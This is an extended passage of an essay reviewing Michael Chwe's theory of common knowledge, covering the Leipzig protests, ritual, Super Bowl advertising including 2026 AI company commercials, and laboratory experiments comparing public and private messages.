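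Dale, in *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’*, thinks this account starts too late. A general in the Stasi, the secret police, complained that the peace prayers didn't need to be organised "any longer", and Dale stresses those two words, which imply that they once did. Activists had spent years making the church a place for dissent. Two pastors stood up to the church authorities and faced death threats to keep it open to critics, and activists resisted when the prayers were cancelled in 1988. Early the next year, people who had applied to leave the country turned the Monday services into protests. By the autumn, the habit that these organisers had created could continue without them.

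Knowing when and where to gather also didn't settle what to demand. *Diffuse Social Movement Organizations as Focal Points for Novel Demands under Repression* (2025) reports that places where the opposition group New Forum formed early were more likely to take up the demand for reunification with West Germany. People may have needed something else to coordinate their demands around.

Lohmann and Opp disagree about why anyone protested. Opp and colleagues thought that protesters faced a free-rider problem and overcame it by overestimating their own influence. Lohmann answers with a model in which nobody overestimates their influence. Ten people would each gain 1 point if the regime fell, whether or not they protested, and it falls if at least three of them protest. Each has a private cost of protesting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person's protest changes the outcome only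 if exactly two of the other nine protest, so she protests if the chance of that is greater than her cost. The model has three equilibria. Nobody protests in the first, people with costs below about 0.04 protest in the second, and people with costs below about 0.28 protest in the third.

The model shows that some people may protest without any illusions, but it fits Leipzig badly in one respect. In the model, someone certain that a huge crowd was coming would stay at home, because the protest would succeed without her. Chwe's protesters are more willing to go when the crowd is large, because they are less likely to be arrested. The Leipzig crowd grew about sixtyfold in six weeks, which suggests that large crowds attracted people. Lohmann concedes that very large turnouts are a challenge for models of this kind.

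Her earlier paper, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), instead explains the growth as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. Each Monday's turnout revealed more about how bad the regime was, and the demonstrations slowly died out once they had little left to reveal. In Chwe's account, people learned about one another rather than about the regime. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in Leipzig, because a crowd of 100,000 reveals how many people are unhappy and also lets them all see that the others know it.

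### Why close friends matter more than distant acquaintances

Many Leipzigers went to the city centre in small groups of friends. In Opp and Gern's survey, having friends who took part helped predict whether a person did. The sociologist Doug McAdam found something similar among applicants to the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Applicants with a close tie to another potential volunteer were more likely to take part, but a distant tie made no difference.

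This is surprising, because news travels faster through distant ties. Close friends tend to know the same people, so they mostly tell each other things their other friends have already heard. Chwe compares two networks of thirty people, each of whom gets news from three others. After news has passed along four links, each person has heard from about a third of the group in the close-knit network and from almost everyone in the loose one.

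His explanation is that close friends know more about what their friends know. Suppose Karin, Jens, Uwe and Petra will each protest only if at least three of them do, and each knows how willing their own friends are but nothing about anyone else. In the first arrangement, they form a square. Karin and Uwe are both friends with Jens and Petra, and there are no other friendships. Karin knows that she, Jens and Petra would make three. But Jens doesn't know whether Petra is willing, and Karin doesn't know whether Uwe is. If Uwe isn't, Jens knows of only two willing people, himself and Karin, and will stay at home. Karin therefore stays at home, and so does everyone else, for the same reason.

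Now suppose Karin, Jens and Petra are all friends with one another, and Uwe is friends only with Petra. There are still four friendships. But Karin now knows that Jens and Petra know about each other, so all three can go and only Uwe stays at home.

Wenzel Matiaske, who reviewed the book in 2008, found this part more interesting than the chapters on marketing but too brief. The evidence for Chwe's explanation is indirect. Close friends may instead be better at persuading each other, as McAdam thought. When McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later took account of which organisations people belonged to, the effect of close ties disappeared. Chwe replies that close ties and membership of organisations may both be signs of belonging to a group whose members all know that the others are willing. He suggests that researchers running surveys like the one in Leipzig also ask whether a protester's friends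 knew each other, which would test his explanation more directly.

### Other explanations of ritual

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained ceremonies by their meaning. He compared the royal tours of Elizabeth I with those of a fourteenth-century Javanese king. Townsmen dressed as virtues such as Wisdom and Justice greeted Elizabeth, while the Javanese king rode in the middle of a procession with a princess for each point of the compass. Geertz thought each ceremony drew its power from its society's deepest beliefs. He likened a king travelling through his land to a tiger marking its territory with scent.

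Chwe replies that this leaves out the crowds. A tiger that smells a rival's scent keeps away without knowing what any other tiger has smelled, but a king's subjects needed to know that other subjects had seen him too. Chwe also points out that the French revolutionaries used ceremonies to establish new beliefs, so the power of those ceremonies couldn't have come only from beliefs people already held.

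Chwe treats ceremony as a tool that both rulers and rebels can use. Geertz would have resisted this approach. According to the London Review of Books' summary, he argued in *Negara*, his book on nineteenth-century Bali, that Westerners wrongly treat ceremony as at best a tool for governing.

The sociologist Émile Durkheim emphasized emotion. He argued that people who gather for a shared event become excited, a state he called collective effervescence, and that this binds them together. Randall Collins developed the idea into a theory of "interaction ritual chains", repeated and focused encounters that attach emotion to symbols. According to a summary quoted by the technology writer Eugene Wei, belief without ritual and community is "typically a fickle thing". Eugene d'Aquili and Charles Laughlin focused on the body, arguing that rhythm and repetition put a group's nervous systems into a similar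 state of pleasurable arousal, which makes it easier for the group to act together.

Chwe says arousal can't fully explain why people gather, because they could be aroused separately. He also notes that some rituals work without a crowd. Jewish families hold the Passover seder in their own homes, and someone who sings the national anthem alone can feel united with strangers because she knows they are singing it too. Media events that people watch at home also work without a crowd. Crowds don't always share one mood, either. When students built a barricade during a protest against the Vietnam War, an observer recorded about 250 of them milling around, many still arguing over whether it was worth the risk.

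These replies show that arousal isn't enough and that Geertz's account needs an audience, but they are weaker against Durkheim and Collins. Durkheim can explain why a large crowd matters, since more people may create more excitement, and Collins's focused encounters already involve people attending to the same thing together. The example of the lone singer doesn't settle the matter, because she both feels and knows something. Later scholars mostly keep both ideas. Westman (2011), in *Contemporary Studies of Ritual in Anthropology and Related Disciplines*, lists emotional energy and political power among the themes of recent research, while Kiper and Mauro, in *The New Anthropology of Ritual*, count both group cohesion and coordination among ritual's benefits.

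Juliette Rouchier, who reviewed the book in 2002, admired it but thought that Chwe neglected the symbols and history a society already has, and so could explain rituals only after the fact. Her criticism could apply to the kiva, since a circular room also has other uses. Crawford had more faith in such examples, arguing that common knowledge is so hard to create that there is often no other plausible purpose for an institution that does so. His argument is more convincing for synchronised dancing than for round rooms like the kiva.

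Rouchier also objected that people who want to know what others think can ask them. That is often true in a free country. But in East Germany, asking the wrong person was dangerous, and two friends who talked frankly still didn't know what a stranger across town would do on Monday.

The anthropologist Patrick Heady thinks that people also learn from ceremonies which part to play. *Ringing the First Bell* (Heady 2015) describes the first day of the 2002 school year in a Russian village. The pupils lined up by age around a square, facing inwards, and the new six-year-olds walked round the inside holding their parents' hands. The oldest pupils recited the school rules to them in rhyme. Then a girl from the top class and a boy from the bottom one walked round together while he rang a bell. Like Chwe, Heady thinks it mattered that every child could see the others receiving the same messages. Each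 class also stood where the class above it had stood the year before, so everyone could see each class's new place in the school.

Chwe mostly considers whether people will join in, but a school also needs them to know who does what. It may not need a ceremony for either purpose. Heady couldn't remember a similar ceremony at his own school in north London, where the law required children to attend and a timetable showed them where to go.

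## Broadcasts: knowing that millions are watching

People at a ceremony can see who else is paying attention, but a television viewer has to infer who else is watching from what she knows about the programme. If she sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl, American football's annual final, she can be fairly sure that many of the people she meets the next day saw it too, and that they will assume the same about her. If she sees it during an obscure late-night film, she learns just as much about the product but almost nothing about who else has heard of it.

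Chwe contrasts a broadcast with phone calls. During the 1996 Republican primary campaign, a company working for Bob Dole called more than ten thousand voters in Iowa. The callers said they were from "Iowa Farm Families" and attacked the flat tax proposed by Dole's rival Steve Forbes. When critics objected, a Dole spokesperson replied that the calls mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Even if the words were identical, a voter who answered the phone had little idea whether anyone else had received such a call, while a voter who saw the commercial knew that others were seeing it. This difference would exist even if fewer than ten thousand people had watched the commercial.

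A voter who only wanted to judge the tax plan could have done so from either message. But a voter who would back Forbes only if he looked likely to win also needed to know what other voters had heard about him.

Private messages also have advantages. Harry Reichenbach, an early theatre publicist, spread a rumour that a rival's new theatre stood on quicksand. Chwe points out that if Reichenbach had made the claim publicly, the rival could have denied it publicly.

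### Media events

Viewers can be most certain that others are watching when every channel is showing the same thing. In *Media Events*, Dayan and Katz (1992) studied about a dozen such broadcasts, including John F. Kennedy's funeral, Anwar el-Sadat's flight to Jerusalem in 1977 and the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana. They sorted the broadcasts into contests, such as the Olympics and presidential debates; conquests, such as the Moon landing or a leader's visit to an enemy country; and coronations, which include the weddings and funerals of prominent people.

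They defined a media event narrowly, as a live broadcast from outside the studio that interrupts normal programming. Its organisers, usually a public body such as a parliament or a royal household, plan and announce it in advance. Presenters treat it with reverence, and a very large audience feels obliged to watch.

Several of these features also help viewers to learn about one another. Because the broadcasts are announced in advance, everyone knows when the audience will assemble. People tell each other that they have to watch, and many invite friends round and prepare special food. Dayan and Katz wrote of audiences of up to 500 million, and found their size all the more awesome because everyone watching was aware of it. Their explanation of what these broadcasts do is closer to Durkheim's than to Chwe's, since they emphasise viewers' shared feeling of membership. The Super Bowl only partly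 fits their definition because American broadcasters help to organise it.

They left out disasters. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a great news event, but nobody had planned it, so they assigned it to a different genre. Fifteen years later, Katz and Liebes (2007), in *‘No More Peace!’*, wrote that such events should have been included. They argued that live coverage of disaster, terror and war had pushed ceremonies aside. Competing channels were less willing to join in national celebrations, and light, mobile equipment let crews broadcast from almost anywhere. Viewers had also become more cynical, as each new handshake between Israeli and Arab leaders raised less hope than the last. Liebes used the term "disaster marathons" for the hours or days of unbroken coverage of a single catastrophe that replaced ceremonies.

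Katz and Liebes presented this as an impression. They didn't count broadcasts, and they said it was hard to tell whether major disasters had become more frequent. Rothenbuhler (2010), in *Media Events in the Age of Terrorism and the Internet*, preferred to treat both ceremonies and disruptive events as ritual communication.

The distinction between live ceremonies and live disaster coverage matters less for common knowledge than it did in these works. Someone watching live coverage of an attack can infer a vast audience as easily as someone watching a royal wedding. But the audience for a ceremony is better prepared, because broadcasters spend hours or even days beforehand explaining its timetable and symbols, so viewers know what part they are to play. After a disaster, it may be common knowledge that something terrible has happened, even though nobody knows what anyone else will do about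 it.

A ceremony can gain from being repeated every year, but frequent attacks can come to feel routine. Katz and Liebes report that this happened in Israel during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and that broadcasters gave attacks marathon coverage less often as they multiplied.

### Products that are worth more when others buy them

Unlike most ceremonies, advertising has a price, so what companies buy and how much they pay may show how much they value a shared audience.

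Chwe's leading example is the Macintosh, which Apple introduced in January 1984 with a sixty-second commercial during the Super Bowl. Nielsen (2026), the company that measures American television audiences, puts the audience for that game at 77.6 million. Potential buyers faced a coordination problem because the Macintosh was completely incompatible with existing personal computers. Its owners could easily exchange data only with each other, and there would be little software for it unless many people bought one.

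Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a Macintosh brings its buyer 2 points if it catches on and loses her 3 if it flops. As in the email game, buying is worthwhile if she thinks success is at least 60 percent likely. A brochure in the post might convince her that the machine is excellent but leave her estimate at 40 percent, because she can't tell who else received one. She learns from the commercial that tens of millions of people have heard about the same computer, and that some of them write software. If this raises her estimate to at least 60 percent, she buys, although she has learned nothing more about the machine itself. She may still expect other people to hold back, as with any broadcast.

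People did buy the computer. In the blog post *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad*, Dubach puts sales at $155 million within three months. But nobody who saw the commercial thought that few others had seen it, so we can't tell how much of this was due to viewers knowing that many others were watching and how much to a striking film about a new kind of computer.

The company behind the Discover credit card launched it with six commercials during the 1986 Super Bowl. Shoppers had little use for the card unless shops accepted it, and shops had little reason to accept it unless shoppers carried it, so it helped to reach both at once. The job-listing website Monster.com likewise needed employers and job seekers to arrive together. It advertised during the 1999 Super Bowl and during Barbara Walters's television interview with Monica Lewinsky, which drew an audience almost as large. Chwe takes the choice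 of the interview as a sign that the company wanted a huge shared audience rather than football fans or prestige.

A product can also be worth more to a buyer, for purely social reasons, when others buy it. People may see a film so that they can talk about it at work, or buy a popular beer because their guests will probably like it. Fear of embarrassment can also make people's choices depend on what others do. Listerine was a surgical antiseptic until its makers began selling it as a mouthwash in the 1920s, and few people would have tried gargling with it if they thought no one else did. The advertisements gave bad breath an obscure medical name, halitosis, which made it sound like a common condition. At the campaign's height, the newspapers and magazines that carried it had a combined readership of 110 million a month, so readers could guess that others had seen it too. Profits rose fortyfold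 in seven years.

Chwe thinks the campaign worked partly because friends wouldn't discuss the subject. One headline began "If your friends were entirely frank with you". People couldn't ask each other what was normal, but they could see what everyone was reading.

He also counted Super Bowl commercials from 1989 to 2000. There were 86 for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. The large number of men watching may explain the beer and car commercials, but it is a less convincing explanation for Diet Pepsi or American Express.

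### What advertisers paid for large audiences

Chwe turned to ordinary programmes because a count of commercials can't separate publicity from the many other attractions of the Super Bowl. He followed 119 brands that advertised on the three big American networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, through October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989, which gave him 357 monthly campaigns. For every programme, he had the ratings company's estimates of how many households watched, what kinds of people watched, and what a commercial cost.

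He classed 18 of the brands as "social", meaning a person is more likely to buy them if other people do. Apart from the computers, these were mostly things people consume with others from outside their household. He expected their makers to choose popular programmes and pay more for each household they reached. Advertisers usually express this price as a cost per thousand. A company that spends $45,000 on commercials and reaches households 15 million times in all has paid $3 per thousand.

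| Type of brand | Number of brands | Average audience (millions of households) | Average cost per thousand households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 13 | 7.3 | $10.5 |
| Computers | 2 | 5.4 | $9.5 |
| Pizza | 1 | 9.5 | $9.1 |
| Wine | 1 | 7.9 | $9.1 |
| US Army | 1 | 5.9 | $10.1 |
| All social brands | 18 | 7.1 | $10.2 |
| All other brands | 101 | 5.6 | $5.4 |

Both predictions held on average. Makers of social brands chose programmes with larger audiences and paid nearly twice as much per household as makers of detergent, cereal, shampoo and the like.

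Popular programmes may simply attract viewers whom advertisers value more. Chwe tested this with regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Advertisers did pay extra to reach working women, men aged 35 to 49, and households with incomes above $60,000. After he allowed for audience make-up, the time of year, and the share of households each campaign reached in a month, social brands still paid $1.17 more per thousand, or about 20 percent. The gap was $4.29 when he allowed only for the time of year, so audience make-up and campaign reach account for nearly three quarters of it.

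He included each campaign's monthly reach because audiences can overlap. Two commercials that each reach 5 million households may together reach far fewer than 10 million, since some households see both. A single slot that reaches 10 million different households could be worth more for that reason alone. In the regressions, however, reach made almost no difference to the price.

Campaigns for social brands consistently cost more than other campaigns that reached the same share of households, whether that share was small or nearly all of them. Companies might pay heavily for the biggest programmes to reach people who watch little else on television, but that wouldn't explain the difference, because two campaigns with the same reach should then have cost about the same, whatever they were selling.

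Makers of social brands advertised heavily, but many other companies spent as much in total and still paid much less per household. This suggests that the makers of social brands didn't buy expensive slots just because they had used up the cheap ones.

Chwe could not test some other explanations and could only argue about them. Viewers may remember commercials better when they enjoy the programme, or take an expensive slot as a sign of a good product. Networks may bargain harder over their few hits. He answers that these effects would make popular programmes expensive for every advertiser, but would give makers of social brands no special reason to buy them. This answer is less convincing if viewers treat an expensive slot as a sign of quality. Someone choosing a computer needs its maker to stay in business, so evidence that the company can afford the slot may reassure her more than it would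 someone choosing soap.

The main weakness is that 13 of the 18 social brands are beers. Chwe acknowledges that he may have measured what companies will pay to reach beer drinkers. Correcting for age, sex and income helps only if beer drinkers don't differ in other ways that advertisers care about. He suggests looking at shoes, clothing and soft drinks, which appeal to different people.

The computers are also a problem. They are the sample's clearest case of a product that needs other users, yet the two computer brands advertised on programmes with slightly smaller audiences than the average for the non-social brands. They did pay a high price per household, but perhaps to reach people who could afford a computer.

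The data have other limits. The prices were estimates based on what the networks reported, not on actual sales, and the brands were those that the ratings company's clients had asked it to track. Each brand appears three times among the 357 campaigns, so they provide less independent evidence than 357 unrelated campaigns would. Chwe also tested audience size and type of product in separate regressions. The $1.17 is therefore the extra amount that makers of social brands paid over the usual price for similar viewers, and some of it may not have been for popularity.

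Even if advertisers did pay extra for publicity, they wouldn't always be paying to solve a coordination problem. Master Lock advertised during twenty Super Bowls in a row, with a commercial in which a padlock survived a gunshot. The owner of a padlock doesn't need her neighbours to buy the same one, but she benefits if burglars have heard that it is tough.

The figures are consistent with Chwe's account but don't establish it. Companies pay more per household for large audiences, and the type of product seems to matter, but the evidence about product type comes from a few brands, most of which sell the same kind of drink.

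### AI companies at the 2026 Super Bowl

The Super Bowl is still the largest regular gathering on American television, even as audiences for most other programmes have shrunk. An average of 125.6 million people watched on 8 February 2026, according to Nielsen, slightly fewer than the record 127.7 million the year before. The audience has grown since 1984 partly because the population is larger and because, since 2020, Nielsen has counted people who watch in bars and other places outside the home. The share of households watching fell from 46.4 percent in 1984 to 39.7 percent in 2026.

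A thirty-second Super Bowl slot cost about $8 million on average, and Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* (2026) reported that some companies paid more than $10 million. The average is about $64 per thousand viewers. Dubach gives $20 to $30 as the usual range for evening television, so Super Bowl advertisers pay two or three times as much per viewer. Some of the difference must be for attention, because many people watch the game partly for the commercials.

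OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta all bought advertising time during Super Bowl LX (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl*). Nearly a quarter of the commercials featured AI, according to EMARKETER's *AI took center stage at Super Bowl LX*. OpenAI promoted its coding assistant, Codex. Google showed a mother and son using its chatbot, Gemini, to picture their new home. Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of its chatbot, Claude, and mocked OpenAI's plan to put them in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that Anthropic's commercials were funny but dishonest (Fortune, 2026).

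If Chwe is right, companies whose products depend on other users should especially want this audience. They should prefer one huge audience to many small ones with the same total, and launch all at once rather than gradually.

Ai.com is the company that fits best. It was building a network of AI agents, according to afaqs!'s *AI.com launches with Super Bowl ad, signals push to mainstream AI agents*, and a network is worth more with more people in it. It launched on the day of the Super Bowl with a commercial inviting viewers to claim a personal username. So many came at once that the site crashed within minutes, Tom's Hardware reported. The crash shows that a broadcast can get many people to do the same thing at once, but not that they expected the network to be useful. Good usernames are scarce, so some viewers may have hurried to get one before other people did.

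Codex, Gemini and Claude fit this pattern less well, because each can be useful to someone even if nobody else uses it. An employee might still hesitate to use a chatbot if she suspects that her colleagues regard it as cheating, much as nobody wanted to be the first to gargle with antiseptic. Anthropic's promise could also gain from publicity. If the company broke it, each customer would know that millions of others had heard it too, which might make complaints easier to organise.

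Two sellers of weight-loss drugs, Ro and Hims & Hers, also advertised during the 2026 game, although a drug works in the body however many other people take it. The theory could still explain their ads if patients feel less ashamed once they know that taking the drug is ordinary, as with Listerine. But if medicine and mouthwash both count as products that people want others to buy, few products don't, and the theory would fit almost any list of advertisers. To test it properly, researchers would have to classify the products before looking at where companies advertised them.

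Companies also buy slots for simpler reasons. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in AdExchanger's *AI Made A Record Play During Super Bowl LX* that many AI companies wanted to connect with consumers and make their products better known. That requires each viewer to hear about the product, but not to know who else has. Other companies may want to look established. At least fourteen internet companies advertised during the 2000 game, and Dubach counts eight or more that went bust within a decade. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX advertised in 2022 and was bankrupt within nine months. Viewers who join something because they know everyone has heard of it may all be making the same mistake.

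### Do Super Bowl advertisements sell through common knowledge?

Ad prices show what advertisers expect to gain, but those expectations could be wrong. Hartmann and Klapper (2018), in *Super Bowl Ads*, instead estimated how much beer and soda the commercials sold by comparing places where more and fewer households watched. This comparison is useful because advertisers can't choose how many people see their commercials in each city. Viewing depends largely on how much local people care about the two teams playing.

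A study of 55 local markets and six Super Bowls found that commercials aired during the game could greatly increase a brand's sales, but most of the gains disappeared when two major rivals both advertised (Stanford University, 2015).

The extra sales were concentrated in later weeks that also had sporting events. Hartmann and Klapper then checked viewing figures for the national college basketball tournament and found that a brand's sales rose more with basketball viewing in places where more people had seen its Super Bowl commercials. They concluded that the commercials had linked the brand with watching sport, so that people thought of it when the next big game came round.

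Associating a beer with sport is a different mechanism from common knowledge, because a viewer who makes the association may buy the beer without wondering what anybody else has seen. The gains from advertising are lost when rivals both advertise, which fits this account because two brands can't easily have the same association to themselves. It would also fit Chwe's account, because if two beers are equally famous, a host can't learn from the broadcast which one her guests will expect.

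One of Hartmann and Klapper's findings counts somewhat against Chwe. People often watch the Super Bowl with friends, so by his argument hosts should pick a beer that everyone knows from television. In the week before the game, some brands sold well for the occasion and others didn't, but the difference was unrelated to whether a brand advertised that year or had ever advertised at a Super Bowl.

However, their method would miss much of the effect that Chwe describes. Viewers in every city know that the whole country is watching. If that knowledge makes them readier to buy, it does so everywhere, so the effect largely cancels out when researchers compare cities. The comparison mostly measures the effect of more people seeing the commercial. Klapper, quoted in INFORMS's *Are Super Bowl ads worth it*, made the related point that some commercials provoke conversations that reach people who didn't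 watch the game, so the study may underestimate what the advertisers gained. Beer and soda are also familiar products. Hardly anyone needs reassurance that other people will drink Budweiser, whereas buyers of the first Macintosh had good reason to wonder whether anyone else would buy one.

Films are a better test in that respect, since each one is new and people like to see what others are talking about. *Super returns to Super Bowl ads?* (Varian, Stephens-Davidowitz and Smith, 2017) similarly compared the home cities of the two teams with other cities, and found that a commercial costing about $3 million brought in an average of $8.4 million in extra ticket sales on opening weekend. This is strong evidence that the commercials worked. But more people in the home cities had seen them, so the extra sales could have come simply from more people having heard of the film.

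To separate the two mechanisms, researchers would need to show people the same message and vary only what they believed about who else had seen it. This is hard to do with a national broadcast but fairly simple in a laboratory.

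## Experiments comparing public and private messages

In most experiments comparing public and private versions of the same message, more people act together after the public version. But the difference ranges from very large to zero, and in one experiment private messages worked better than an announcement. Nearly all the evidence comes from simple games played in laboratories or online.

### The butcher and the baker

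Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, paid people to play butchers and bakers in an online market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that she earned only if the butcher chose to make hot dogs. The butcher had a matching choice.

Players learned that working together would pay well that day. Some heard this from a messenger who didn't tell them what their partner knew. Others also learned that their partner had heard the news, or that their partner had heard it and knew that they had too. The rest heard it over a loudspeaker, and so did their partners.

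In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*, Thomas gave round figures for the results. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Peters and colleagues repeated the study in 2019.

| What a player knew | Chose to work together, 2014 | Chose to work together, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working together would pay | About 15% | 39% |
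| The partner knew this too | About 50% | 43% |
| The partner also knew that the player knew | About 50% | 55% |
| Everyone had heard it over the loudspeaker | About 85% | 70% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the effect of publicity. A player in the top row doesn't know whether her partner has heard the news, so she has a good reason to make rolls even if she never thinks about higher-order beliefs. The middle rows are a fairer comparison because those players know the message reached their partner. Compared with the middle rows, the loudspeaker still raised the share of players who worked together by about 35 percentage points in 2014.

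The original study had four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The replication used 247 people and excluded another 345. Its four groups were in the same order, and differences as large as those between them would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002), but they were much smaller than in 2014. The share rose by only 15 points from the third row to the loudspeaker, which is about nine people if the groups were equal in size. That is too few to be confident about this step on its own. Inattentive players may explain some of the shrinkage, since random choices pull a group's share towards 50 percent.

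It is less clear that the players were weighing probabilities. If they were, more of them should have taken the risk when working together paid better. But Thomas said only about 15 percent of players with private knowledge worked together, even when the researchers varied the payouts. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) interprets the study as showing that people's attempts to coordinate didn't depend on the payoffs. That fits poorly with the calculations behind common p-belief. Players may instead have treated the loudspeaker as a familiar sign that it was safe to join in.

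### What people infer from a public event

In earlier experiments, people coordinated after public announcements, but they may not have done so by working out who knew what. A loudspeaker could work as a signal even if nobody who heard it thought about what anyone else knew. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, explain this gap with the example of corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any beliefs about other corals.

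In one experiment, researchers asked people what the characters in short stories would believe. In one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally are talking in their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Sally is indoors when her roommate phones to tell her about the crash and mentions that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally knows.

Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking various thoughts. When the event was public, their average rating was 88 for the thought that it had happened. For a thought with two levels, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", it was 76, compared with 74 for four levels and 73 for six. A perfect reasoner would have given 100 every time. Participants were less certain than that, but their ratings barely fell between two levels and six. If they had been working through the levels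 one at a time, they should have become much less sure by the sixth.

The researchers also showed participants a sentence with eighteen nested levels, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. Participants answered by choosing which of three commentators they agreed with. For public events, 63 percent chose the commentator who thought that Edward and Sally both knew, however many levels were added. When only one of the two knew about the other, 23 percent chose that commentator.

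A second study used cartoons of two security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5 percent of participants accepted the eighteen-level belief, compared with 17.5 percent when bookshelves hid the guards from each other.

That 17.5 percent were wrong, and many others rated the nested thoughts too high. Even when neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill, participants gave these thoughts average ratings of 30 to 36. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a version of the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they themselves know. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, thinking that one of their situations justified two levels of belief until the third noticed that it didn't.

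After exclusions, only 60 people remained in the written study and 57 in the cartoon study. Participants judged what two fictional characters believed and had nothing at stake in their answers. The characters could also see each other, unlike people watching a broadcast at home. The results make it more plausible that people infer every level of belief from an event in plain view, as Lewis described, but only in scenes where that inference is easiest.

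The wording of a message can affect how public it seems. James Lee and Steven Pinker wrote a story in which Michael drives his colleague Lisa home after dinner and either hints at sex by inviting her to see the view from his balcony or proposes it outright. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, readers stayed certain of what each character believed about the other's beliefs after the outright proposal, but after the hint they became less sure with each level of belief the questions added.

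Publicity can also affect how people feel when they are being watched. Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker asked people to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges, whom the singers could see on a screen. Some singers believed the judges didn't know they were visible, while others believed the video ran both ways and everyone knew it. The judges were a recording, so they behaved the same in both cases. Singers were embarrassed either way, but much more so when they thought the judges knew the singers could see them. The singers had nothing to coordinate, so the difference can't have come from predicting whether a partner would join in.

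### Treating shared knowledge as common knowledge

If people tend to overestimate what others know, they may act together without a public event, and sometimes regret it. Bolander and colleagues tested this with 802 people, using a game about two coworkers who arrive at work by bus, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before nine, they want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at nine or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a heavy penalty.

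Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows she has time for coffee, but her colleague may not arrive until nine. At 8:40, she knows that both of them are early enough, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be worried that she won't arrive until nine. At 8:30, she knows that her colleague knows they are both early, but she can't be sure her colleague knows that she knows it. As in the email game, however early they arrive, it never becomes common knowledge that they have time for coffee. The only plan that never separates them is for both to go to the office every day.

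Almost nobody played that way. About half of the people who arrived at 8:50 chose the canteen, as did about 90 percent of those who arrived at 8:40. Players distinguished between knowing that they themselves were early and knowing that both players were, but further levels of knowledge had little effect on their choices.

The 680 online players each started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it every round, depending on what the pair did and how confident they had said they were. If both players had always gone to the office and said so with full confidence, each would have had $9.80 left after ten rounds. On average, players kept $2.36. When one colleague arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs went to different places, and players hardly changed how they played after losing money this way.

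Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before nine if the participant had arrived at 8:10. Nearly nine in ten said yes. They may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, but their answers to another question suggest a similar belief. When asked what arrival time would make the canteen safe if they could agree on one beforehand, fewer than 4 percent said no such time existed.

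Bolander and colleagues call this "the curse of shared knowledge", but the early arrivals had good reason to go to the canteen. Someone who arrives at 8:20 will have a colleague who came at 8:10 or 8:30, and nearly everyone who arrives at those times goes to the canteen. If she went to the office because game theory recommended it, she would probably cause the penalty. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met for coffee more than 80 percent of the time. Shared knowledge was usually enough for them, as Lederman would expect of people who rely on their experience of how others behave. It was not enough near the cut-off, where each player had a real reason to doubt the other.

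The experiment had no public announcement, so researchers couldn't measure how many of those failures one would prevent. They could have done so by adding a lobby sign that lit up whenever both colleagues had arrived before nine.

### Reading advice aloud

The butchers and bakers worked in pairs, but most public events matter to larger groups. Economists have used the weak-link game to study groups. In this game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. An aeroplane, for example, can't leave until the slowest crew has finished its work.

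In one version, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. Two players who both pick 7 earn 13 points each. Picking 1 always earns 7 points, and picking 7 while the other player picks 1 earns only 1 point. If 1 and 7 were the only choices, 7 would be better whenever the other player was more than 50 percent likely to pick it.

Small doubts add up in a large group. Suppose each person is 95 percent likely to pick 7. Someone with one partner can be 95 percent confident that picking 7 will pay off. In a group of nine, the chance that all eight others pick 7 is only 66 percent (0.95 to the eighth power). In a group of fourteen it is 51 percent, so picking 7 would hardly be worth the risk. In the first large experiment on the game, published in 1990, groups of this size always fell to the lowest number.

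Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, tried to prevent this with advice. Groups played the game and then left advice for the players who replaced them. Some new groups received the advice privately. In others, all the players received the full set of advice in writing and knew that everyone else had it too, which the researchers called "almost common knowledge". In a third set of groups, the advice was also read aloud. According to Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, groups reached the best outcome only when they heard the advice aloud, and those with almost common knowledge ended up with the worst outcome.

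This result is striking because the written advice added only one doubt, which was whether the other players had read it. The calculation above suggests why this doubt could matter so much in a large group. But the message varied because previous players wrote it, and many of them advised their successors to play safe.

In 2010, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave groups of five a fixed recommendation to choose the highest number. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, the recommendation failed whether players read it on paper or heard it aloud. These players coordinated only when the researchers publicly announced a larger bonus. Groups that stayed together generally succeeded even without the recommendation. Watching each other play for several rounds gives people better evidence about what will happen next than an announcement can.

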